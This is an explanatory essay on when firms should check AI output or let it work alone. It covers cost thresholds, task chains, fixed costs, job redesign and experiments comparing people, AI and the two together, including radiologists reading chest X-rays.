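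In this model, a well-informed worker spends less time on each draft as the machine improves. Errors still slip through at a rate of 0.85 per cent, so accuracy does not improve until the worker stops checking altogether.

Checking time also limits the gain in speed. In the bank statement example, a clerk who checks everything can never work more than five times as fast as by hand. Lijo calculates that for GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, expert review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times.

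A firm also has to measure q before it can act on it. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below some level x, it must check about 3/x drafts and find no errors. That is about 150 drafts for the 2 per cent threshold in the example, and about 1,600 if errors cost ten times as much. A machine with a true error rate of 1 per cent is good enough to work alone at the 2 per cent threshold, but it has less than a one-in-four chance of producing 150 drafts without an error. Firms that test this carefully will therefore switch well after the machine reaches the threshold given by the formula.

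Firms have good reason to be cautious about ending checks. Checking for too long wastes at most $6 a statement, while stopping too early, with a machine at 0.90, raises the cost from $9 to $33 a statement.

Lijo tested the threshold on an AI reviewer that checked drafts based on company filings and knew the costs of checks and errors. Given the true error rate, the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything close to the break-even point. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, up from none. The result shows that the rule can describe a decision-maker with explicit costs, but it is not evidence about clerks, because the reviewer was a language model.

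Checking can also cost a firm more than the reviewer's wage, because other work waits while the reviewer checks a draft. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of this delay and finds that the reviewer should check only drafts whose risk of error is above a cut-off. If the delay doubles the cost of a check in the example to $12, the automation threshold falls to 0.96. A firm short of experienced staff may therefore let the machine work alone sooner than a firm with staff to spare.

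The relevant loss depends on who makes the decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it, in an institution with more at stake than the worker. Suppose a clerk would bear only $90 of the $330 loss, through a reprimand or a lost bonus, but all of the effort of checking. That clerk stops checking at 0.90, although the firm would want checks up to 0.98, so the task becomes automated without any manager deciding it.

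### Sorting the cases

A single success rate hides the difference between easy and messy statements. Suppose the machine can sort 100 statements by difficulty, and its probability of getting each one right is 0.995 for 70 of them, 0.90 for another 20 and 0.10 for the last 10, an average of 0.89. A firm that looks only at the average checks all 100, which costs about $940 and takes about 31 hours of the clerk's time. A firm that applies the thresholds to each group lets the machine finish the 70 alone, checks the 20 and gives the 10 to the clerk, which costs about $600 and takes 16 hours.

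The second firm has automated 70 of its bank statements, though from outside it seems to have augmented its clerk, who still works on statements every day. Much of what studies record as partial automation may be a mixture of this kind, in which the clerk's hours depend on how many cases move from one group to the next as the machine improves. Sorting works only if the machine's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy. The right cut-off also differs between cases, because a wrong payment costs more than a wrong reference number.

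### When accuracy costs money

So far the machine's success rate has been a given. In practice a firm can often buy a better one, and each improvement tends to cost more than the last. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this is why the cheapest choice is often partial automation. They write the firm's cost of a task as

[δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ(a, Y)

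Here wτY is the wage bill if people do everything, where w is the wage, τ is the time per decision and Y is the number of decisions. The technology could take over a share δ of the work. A system of accuracy a saves a fraction r(a) of that share and costs κ(a, Y) to build and run.

Suppose a firm has a wage bill of $1 million, and the technology could take over 60 per cent of it. A system that saves 80 per cent of that share cuts the wage bill to $520,000. If the system costs $300,000, the firm spends $820,000 in total, less than the original $1 million, so it adopts the system. A perfect system would save another $120,000 in wages, so the firm buys it only if the extra accuracy costs less than that.

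Li and colleagues applied this to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. To find r(a), they measured how much uncertainty a system removes. If a biologist has to choose among 500 equally likely species, a system that narrows them to five removes about three-quarters of the uncertainty, so they count it as saving three-quarters of the biologist's time on that choice.

To find what accuracy costs, they trained an image model in 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of categories. Their estimates for two sizes of system show how quickly returns diminish. The larger system has four times the data and takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. It raises the labour saved from 80 to 91 per cent in a task with two categories, and from 35 to 75 per cent in a task with 500.

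The other data cover 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who knew these occupations to get the error rates of ordinary workers, and took these as the standard a machine has to match. Wages and firm sizes came from government statistics.

One study finds that automation is worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of visual work, measured by pay, if each firm builds its own systems. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. People keep doing the rest, although the technology could do it.

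How much firms automate also depends on the type of task. If firms in the same industry share systems, machines could take over 24 per cent of airport security screeners' time, nearly all of it without human help, because screeners sort images into a handful of categories. Zoologists and wildlife biologists choose among more than 250 categories, and machines could take over 6 per cent of their time, all of it through partial automation.

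This model leaves out both c and L. It assumes that people finish whatever the system leaves uncertain and spend no time looking for its mistakes, which overstates the case for partial automation. It also lets a system work alone as soon as it makes no more mistakes than a typical worker, even where a mistake is very expensive, which overstates the case for full automation. The estimate of 10.8 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

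### Fixed costs and scale

The main obstacle for a single firm is the system's fixed cost. Li and colleagues put the engineering cost of one vision system at about $3.5 million over five years, or roughly $770,000 a year. Suppose a system for bank statements cost the same and got 95 per cent of them right. If the firm checks its output, the system saves $22.50 a statement, so it pays for itself only above about 34,000 statements a year, the full-time work of 17 clerks.

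If the firm could raise the success rate to 99 per cent for another $500,000 a year, the machine could work alone. That would save a further $4.20 a statement, so the extra spending would be worthwhile above about 119,000 statements a year. Even with the same wage and technology, small firms would do the work by hand, medium-sized firms would use a cheaper machine and check its work, and the largest would let a better machine work alone.

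Li and colleagues find the same pattern on a larger scale. If every firm has to build its own systems, more than 99.99 per cent of firms adopt nothing. If a supplier builds one system and sells it to a whole industry group, 96.7 per cent of the exposed pay is for tasks worth automating. With one system for the entire economy, which they treat as an upper bound, the figure is 99.6 per cent. Even then, the pay for those tasks is less than 4 per cent of all pay in the United States, since most work is not visual.

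Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build such fixed costs into the task model, so the boundary between people and machines also depends on how much of the task a firm does and differs from firm to firm. They attribute about 63 per cent of the variation between tasks in AI's cost advantage to scale. The March 2026 draft put the share at about three-quarters, so the exact figure is sensitive to the details of the model.

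If computing prices keep falling on their recent trend, computer vision is projected to spread to 23 per cent of American firms by 2035. Those firms employ 60 per cent of workers, because large firms adopt first. In the projection, labour's share of income falls and later recovers, as AI changes from an easy substitute for labour into a poor one. In the March draft, real wages also rise throughout.

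### A sharp threshold without fixed costs

Fixed costs make adoption abrupt, because a firm buys either the whole system or none of it. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) shows that adoption can be abrupt even without fixed costs. In its model, a worker divides a limited amount of time among several tasks. An AI tool produces a fixed mix of tasks and costs no money, but supervising it takes the worker's time. The tool's capability, χ, is its output per hour of supervision.

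The worker uses the tool if an hour spent supervising it is worth more than an hour of the worker's own labour. This depends on capability and also on how well the tool's mix fits the job. A clerk who needs only a few letters a week, and can fit them in between other work at almost no cost, has little use for a tool that writes letters twice as fast. The condition is

χ cos θ > ρ

where θ is the angle between the mix the tool produces and the mix the worker values, and ρ is the value of an hour of the worker's own labour.

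When ρ is 1, a tool with a capability of 1 is useful to nobody. At 1.01 it suits every job within 8 degrees of a perfect fit, and at 1.10 every job within 25 degrees. Going from 1.50 to 1.51 adds only a third of a degree. The first small improvements past the threshold therefore bring in many jobs. Koren and colleagues offer this as a reason why use of a tool can suddenly take off without hype or imitation.

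The model also has a range of capability in which the worker uses the tool for part of the work and does the rest by hand. This range ends when the tool is good enough to take up all of the worker's time. Even then, the worker spends the whole day supervising, which is augmentation by the definition used here. The tool always needs supervision in this model, which therefore cannot show whether supervision will last.

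### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues think partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, "not merely a transitional phase". Their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. If one system serves the whole economy instead, full automation rises from 2.4 to 95.8 per cent of exposed pay, and partial automation falls from 8.4 to 3.8 per cent. Language models are already close to that case, because a few companies sell the same models to everyone and charge by use.

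The claim also depends on accuracy staying expensive. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing time falls by a factor of 1.22 a year. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster, 13-fold each year by Roodman and Bye's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a summary from the research group Epoch AI.

Researchers tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In under 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Estimates also differ between tests, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year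 on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

To see what such rates imply, suppose, again as an invented case, that halving the machine's error rate in the bank statement example doubles its cost per statement. Suppose also that the firm always picks the accuracy that minimises its total cost, whether or not it checks the work. The firm starts by checking a machine that gets 60 per cent of statements right and costs $12 a statement. As prices fall, it buys better machines and keeps checking them, until it replaces a checked machine that is 95.7 per cent accurate with an unchecked one that is 98.7 per cent accurate. The price of accuracy has to fall 86-fold from its starting level before the firm makes this switch.

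| Yearly fall in the price of a given accuracy | Years of checked use |
|---|---|
| 1.22-fold (Li and colleagues' price of computing) | 22 |
| 3.23-fold (the slower mathematics test) | 3.8 |
| 4.7-fold (Epoch AI, two years after a score is first reached) | 2.9 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | 1.7 |

Even if errors cost ten times as much, checked use lasts only 2.8 years at the 13-fold rate, instead of 1.7. If halving the error rate quadruples the machine's cost, checked use lasts 3.2 years. So if prices keep falling as fast as they have recently, the rising cost of accuracy would keep a clerk checking for a few years at most.

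There are good reasons to expect a slower change than that. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A fall in the price of 75 per cent accuracy is also weak evidence about the price of 98.7 per cent. And much of the cost of a custom system is human work. In Li and colleagues' estimates, the $3.5 million is for engineers' time, and eight people label each training image. Those costs don't fall 13-fold a year, so partial automation may well last in specialised visual work but not in tasks that a general language model can do.

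The cost of checking also falls slowly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying depends on human time and experience. They conclude that arrangements with a human in the loop are unstable and that firms will find it profitable to use AI without verifying its work. They add that AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to check.

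The threshold formula supports the core of this argument, because if c and L stay the same while q rises, q eventually passes 1 − c/(L − M). The formula also shows why the firm's choice can be bad for others. If clients bear half of the $330 loss and cannot recover it, the firm counts only $165 and stops checking at 0.956 instead of 0.98. Making firms liable for the whole loss would move the threshold back to 0.98. If a second AI system did the checks, no person would be checking the work, and Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may miss the same errors.

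Some limits on letting the machine work alone don't depend on its price. The law may require a person to sign off, as with the scans that radiologists read. A firm may handle too few cases to establish that the machine is good enough. Or the documents may be so ambiguous that no system gets more than 97 per cent of them right. The firm in the example would then go on checking even if the machine were free.

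## Theory: switching thresholds when tasks follow one another

In the bank statement example, each statement is a separate piece of work that a clerk either checks or doesn't. Most office work is a sequence of tasks, each using the output of the one before. A firm whose machine can do several of these tasks also has to decide at which points a person should check the work. Demirer and colleagues modelled that decision.

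### One check for several steps

They call each unit of work in the sequence a step, where other models would call it a task. A firm can have a person do a step by hand or check the AI's work on it. It can also let AI do several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output, as with the data scientist's report. They call such a run an AI chain, and count its last step as augmented and the rest as automated.

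If the check finds a fault, the worker has the AI do the whole chain again. When the steps have success rates q₁ to qₙ, an attempt succeeds with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, and the worker needs one divided by that many attempts on average. The expected cost of the chain, in the worker's time, is therefore

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check one attempt at the last step. Adding a step to the chain adds no checking time, but it makes each attempt likelier to fail. As in the bank statement example, the AI costs nothing to run and checks catch every error.

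The main example has three steps. The times have no unit in the paper and are read here as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI success rate | AI with checks | Cheaper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 | By hand |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 | By hand |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 | AI |

If the firm considers each step separately and picks the option that takes fewer minutes, the worker does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the worker checks only step 3, an attempt succeeds about one time in four, and the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes.

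The firm automates step 2, even though a person could do it in about half the time, because it lies between steps 1 and 3. When AI does all three steps, nobody has to spend 25 minutes on step 1. Step 3 alone wouldn't justify automating step 2, because chaining only those two steps would take 14.8 minutes, against 10.4 for doing them separately.

The saving depends on the strong assumption that a four-minute check at the end will reveal any mistake in step 1, which takes 25 minutes to check by itself. Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining still saves time if longer chains need longer checks, as long as the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately. In this example, the worker makes about four checks per unit, so the chain stops saving time once covering step 1 adds more than about five minutes to each check. Whether a final check is enough depends on the work.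 A bank reconciliation that balances rules out most wrong amounts, but not a payment that the machine posted to the wrong supplier.

The model also leaves out losses from errors that nobody notices, so the firm never stops checking the final output. The model explains how checks become rarer along a sequence of tasks, but the single-task thresholds are still needed to explain when the firm drops the final check.

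### What happens as AI improves

Demirer and colleagues examine how a firm's choices change as AI improves by considering only steps 2 and 3 and raising the general quality of AI, α, from 0 to 1. The success rate is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, so AI of quality 0.9 gets the easy step right 90 per cent of the time and the hard step about 31 per cent.

| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's minutes per unit | Minutes saved by the next 0.01 |
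|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | AI starts on the easy step, with checks | 14.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | Same | 11.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | Same | 10.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | AI does both, with one check | 9.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | Same | 7.4 | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | Same | 5.1 | 0.58 |

The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it only on the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. Demirer and colleagues use the term "reorganisation thresholds" for the points where the best arrangement changes.

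Between thresholds, better AI only saves repeat attempts, so the gains shrink as fewer of these remain. Past the upper threshold, the same improvement also acts on the hard step, and a 1 per cent rise in α makes an attempt about 12 per cent more likely to succeed, compared with 1 per cent before. The old and new arrangements cost the same at the threshold, but past it the cost falls almost 30 times as fast.

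Under the single-task rule, a firm would automate the hard step once AI's success rate reached 3.5/6, or 0.58. When the step is part of the chain, the threshold falls to 0.42, so a firm that judged each step separately would automate the hard step too late.

Much of the change for workers comes over a small range of α. Raising α from 0.50 to 0.924 cuts the time per unit by 26 per cent. Raising it from 0.924 to 0.95 cuts the remaining time by another 28 per cent, so the firm would have to sell 40 per cent more to keep buying the same hours of labour.

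Demirer and colleagues connect this to the productivity J-curve, the tendency of technologies such as electricity and the computer to bring modest gains until firms reorganise production around them. Garicano makes a similar point from his research with Paul Heaton on American police departments that adopted crime-mapping software in the 1990s and 2000s. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that departments which only installed the computers saw no improvement in crime rates or in the crimes they solved. The gains came where departments also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders to account for results. This supports the idea that gains depend on reorganisation, though it is not evidence about chains in particular.

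### Why the order of the steps matters

Only neighbouring steps can share a check, so whether a step is worth automating can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a workflow has two hard steps like the one above and two easier ones, each taking 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, with a success rate of 0.7. Alone, an easier step takes 8.6 minutes with AI, so a person does it. If easier and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and a unit takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are consecutive, AI does both with a single check, which takes 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes instead of 16 by hand. The unit then takes 24.2 minutes, although a measure of exposure would give both workflows the same score.

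Demirer and colleagues measure this with a fragmentation index. They imagine a planner who knows which steps AI will get right at the first attempt, chains every unbroken run of successes and handles each remaining step in the cheaper way. The index is the expected cost of that plan. When each check takes one unit of time and each step takes at least that long by hand, it equals

Σ (1 − qᵢ) × min(Mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁qᵢ

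where Mᵢ is the time step i takes by hand. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It is large when reliable steps are next to each other, and this lowers the index. For example, four steps that each take two units by hand, with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, score 4.9 in that order and 5.6 if the reliable and unreliable steps alternate. The index is a rough guide, because the proof guarantees only that it lies between a quarter of the firm's true minimum cost and 1.25 times that cost.

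### Tests on real tasks

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two collections of workflows. One treats each O*NET occupation as a workflow, with about 18,000 tasks in all. Human raters judged which of these tasks AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed which ones people used Claude for. O*NET does not list tasks in the order workers do them, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them.

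The other collection comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members write down the steps of business processes, such as procurement, in the order people do them. It covers 525 groups of processes with 13,482 steps and has no information on AI. The researchers gave each step the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar wording, or counted it as untouched by AI if no wording was close enough.

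| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance |
| AI use is likelier beside steps done with AI | 4 to 6 percentage points likelier for each adjacent step, nothing for steps two places away | Too few cases to test |
| Scattered exposure means less AI use | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use for one standard deviation more scatter |

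The runs are short, averaging 1.45 steps, so most consist of a single step. The neighbour effect comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations, and it is sizeable given that people used Claude for only 13 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers counted only uses labelled as automation, on a narrower sample, the effect fell to 2 or 3 points and was mostly indistinguishable from zero.

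In the February 2026 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues reported that scattered exposure lowers AI use at the level of jobs. In the October version, they find this effect only in the business processes, where its size depends on how similar the wording has to be for a step to receive a label. The estimate is negative at every cut-off they tried, ranging from −0.11 to −0.63.

None of this is direct evidence of a chain. The records show that people use Claude for a task, and that neighbouring tasks often have users in common, but not whether anyone hands over two steps together and checks only the last. Neighbouring tasks may also share software or subject matter that makes AI useful for both.

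### What a generated order can show

Using a language model to order tasks could produce false clusters of AI use. The model might place tasks on similar subjects together, and since people use AI more for some subjects than others, tasks done with AI would appear in runs even if they don't follow one another in the actual workflow.

To test for this, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented business processes and asked GPT-5-mini to restore the order. It ordered 70 per cent of adjacent pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and restored the whole sequence for 24 per cent of the processes. On computer records of 215,715 real cases, including traffic fines, hospital treatment for sepsis and loan applications, it ordered 79 per cent of all pairs correctly. Many of its mistakes came from terse labels. For example, it treated "Request Payment" as an employee's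 opening request, but the finance system issues it near the end. Ten other wordings of the instruction led to the same conclusions about runs, neighbours and scatter.

So the model's orderings contain information about sequence, but they don't show that it ordered any particular occupation's tasks correctly, because nobody has recorded the true order. Some occupations may not have a fixed order. An accounts clerk, for example, answers questions about accounts whenever the phone rings. Random mistakes in the order would hide clustering, while grouping tasks by subject would exaggerate it. The tests cannot measure how much of either error remains.

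The business processes avoid this problem because people wrote down the order of the steps. But neighbouring steps often have similar wording, and text matching will tend to give them the same label. One process, for example, lists "evaluate acquisition options" followed by "evaluate merger options". Clustering is the best supported of the three predictions because it appears in both collections despite their different weaknesses. The evidence for the effect of scatter comes only from the business processes.

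### When workers move their time to other tasks

Firms can also automate tasks in bundles for reasons unrelated to checking. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a model in which the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones and does them better.

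Suppose a worker has eight hours to divide among four tasks, and the quality of each task is half the number of hours spent on it. If the worker spends two hours on each, every task has quality 1 and output is 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 1, for a rent worth 1.4 units of output.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
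| 1 | 2.7 | 2.37 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | −0.2 |

If automating one task doesn't pay for itself but automating two together does, the firm automates both or neither. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that firms cannot decide task by task, and that a small improvement or price cut can trigger a large change. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, since the tasks left to people become more valuable. In that case, measures that add up exposure task by task will overstate displacement.

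Demirer and colleagues attribute sudden change to neighbouring steps that share a check. Gans and Goldfarb attribute it to the worker's time, and the order of tasks plays no part in their model.

The economist Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms have the most reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks left to automate. A firm that automates one task of twenty still has to pay a worker, but it saves the whole salary when it automates the last remaining task. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants. A reader's comment on the essay adds that workers in complex jobs might become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

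The O-ring model also has an opposing effect that makes the last task harder to automate profitably, because a worker with only one task left spends the whole day on it and does it very well. In the example, automating the fourth task would cut output from 4 to 1, so the firm would need either a much better machine or a very large saving in pay to justify it. The truck driver lacks this protection because driving was already nearly the whole job.

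This analysis assumes that workers can use the freed time elsewhere. Koren and colleagues point out that most models of bundled tasks, including this one, assume workers can move effort between tasks without limit. If clients have only two hours of questions a day, a clerk who saves four hours on posting cannot use all of that time to give better answers. The firm also needs buyers for the extra output, since output per worker in the example is four times as high.

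### Splitting and merging jobs

So far each worker's steps have been fixed, but in the longer run a firm can also redraw the jobs. Demirer and colleagues model this as a trade-off. A job's cost is the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even while the worker uses only one. For example, a professor who wipes the board is paid a professor's wage for doing it. Splitting the job avoids that waste but adds hand-offs, the time spent passing work between workers.

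| Task | Skill | Time | Hand-off time if the job ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With these figures from their paper, the cheapest design gives tasks 1 and 2 to one worker and task 3 to another, at a cost of 18. Three separate jobs would cost 18.5. If AI does task 1 and leaves only a check that requires a skill of 1, three separate jobs become cheapest, at 10.5 against 11. If AI instead reduces task 3 to a short check, with a skill of 0.3 and a time of 0.2, one worker doing everything is cheapest, at 13.8 against 14.1. The same firm can narrow or widen its jobs depending on which task AI takes on, and Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction.

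Hand-off costs play the same role here as the cost of separating tasks does for Garicano and colleagues, who expect AI to narrow a job only where its tasks can be separated at low cost. Notes on a talk at Princeton list three things that keep tasks together: a need to act at the same moment, knowledge gained in one task that helps in another, and results that an employer can measure only for the job as a whole. Owens reports that Garicano's favourite example is the bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager needs to know that material in the meeting, so handing the research to someone else would weaken the rest of the job.

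Garicano and colleagues also find that productivity rises most where firms break jobs apart, but that wages can fall as workers who lose one task crowd into the remaining ones. In the O-ring model, by contrast, the remaining tasks become more valuable because the worker keeps the whole job.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that the effect on a job depends on the machine. A machine with standard interfaces splits the job, because anyone can pass work to it and take work back. If operating the machine requires the jobholder's knowledge, it can widen the job instead. A firm may also keep a senior worker's job intact, give that worker the machine, and drop the junior who used to do the automated task.

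### When AI replaces whole firms

A job whose tasks belong together is safe from replacement by a colleague using software, but a rival firm may organise the work without that job. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model competition between firms made up of people, AI agents or both. They distinguish competence, which is how well an agent does tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents work together as the firm grows.

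In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, so a low score in either pulls it down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any one of these people but less competent than the team. Tests that compare one machine with one person can therefore overstate how close firms are to replacing people.

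Coordination sets the size of the firm. Output per worker is highest at a size of

1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the members' average coordination score. The coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm has six people. At 0.9 the best size is 16.5, at 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. From 1 upwards there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues argue that AI agents could cross this threshold because copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and have no careers of their own to look after.

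Employment then falls gradually where firms employ people and AI together, as better AI changes the mix. It falls suddenly where firms made up of AI undercut human firms and take their market. Strong bundles protect people because passing work between people loses information, but they are little help against AI firms, which may not have that problem.

Imas and colleagues think current AI is below the threshold, and give this as a reason why it has had little effect on total employment so far. They cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks, often because agents lost context or worked at cross purposes. They also report that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found it hard to stop them from working separately. Newer systems have since replaced those tested in 2025, and nobody has measured a coordination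 score for a real firm. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, and leave open whether AI will cross the threshold.

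## Experiments: people alone, machines alone and the two together

The formulas for a single task assume that a clerk who checks the machine's work catches every error. Researchers can measure how well people check by giving the same cases to people, to a machine, and to people who see the machine's answer.

### Why trials need a machine-only group

Early trials of generative AI compared people working with and without it. In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of a group of professionals doing writing tasks, and those people finished sooner and wrote better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the rollout of an AI assistant to customer-support staff, who then resolved more problems per hour. Both studies found gains from augmentation, but an employer choosing between augmentation and automation also needs to know how well the machine would have done alone.

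Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dating from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, machines alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale, they divided each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. On this scale a gap of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. People with AI did 0.64 better than people without it, which fits the early trials, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine.

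The result depends on which of the two was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the machine was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tests by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
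|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, checking becomes less useful once the machine is better at the task than the people who check it.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better party alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three are too few to support a conclusion.

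These figures also overstate the business case for combining people and machines, because they leave out the person's pay. If the machine alone is as accurate as the machine and a clerk together, a firm has no reason to pay the clerk.

### Radiologists with and without AI

One of the most detailed experiments tested radiologists, whose occupation Hinton expected to disappear. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Each read some X-rays without any other information, some with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with an AI model's estimates, and some with both. The model was trained on about 224,000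 X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition without access to the histories.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

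The radiologists did not achieve that gain when they saw the AI's estimates. Their own estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took 4 per cent longer. Clinical history cut their average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. This is the usual argument for augmentation, but the AI's advice still did not improve their accuracy on average.

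Checking the machine also took as long as doing the task, which is the case in which a firm skips the checking stage.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses offset each other. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, since a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference and the participants did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the scans.

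### How good advice makes a judgement worse

Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. From the X-ray, a radiologist estimates the probability at 40 per cent, then learns that the AI's estimate is 30 per cent. If the AI's estimate is based on the same signs but is more accurate, the radiologist should lower the probability towards 30 per cent. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will notice that 30 per cent is three times the usual rate, take this as further evidence of the condition, and raise the probability. With the average weights that Agarwal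 and colleagues estimate, it rises to about 50 per cent.

The radiologist has counted the same shadow on the X-ray twice, which can move their assessment in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight is a milder mistake because, on its own, it only makes the assessment move too little in the right direction.

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what double-counting should do to them. The average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a quarter of readings, the AI's advice should still help, and error fell by 0.095. In another 23 per cent, it should push the radiologist the wrong way, and error rose by 0.042. In the rest, radiologists should move the right way but may go too far, and error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares of the readings, the three effects nearly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance,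 so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the four conditions.

People can also go wrong by deferring to the machine or making less effort. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which people took the AI's suggestion and stopped looking for other information, and studies in which people ignored good advice because they disliked automation. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, people did better overall with a less precise AI because they were more attentive when using it.

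A firm therefore cannot rely on a formula that treats the number of errors its clerks catch as fixed. That number changes with the machine's accuracy, how confident the machine appears, and how much of its evidence the clerks have already seen.

### Three paths as the machine improves

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses double-counting to predict how the best arrangement changes as AI improves. In the model, a person and an AI each have some of the information relevant to a decision, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the overlap twice.

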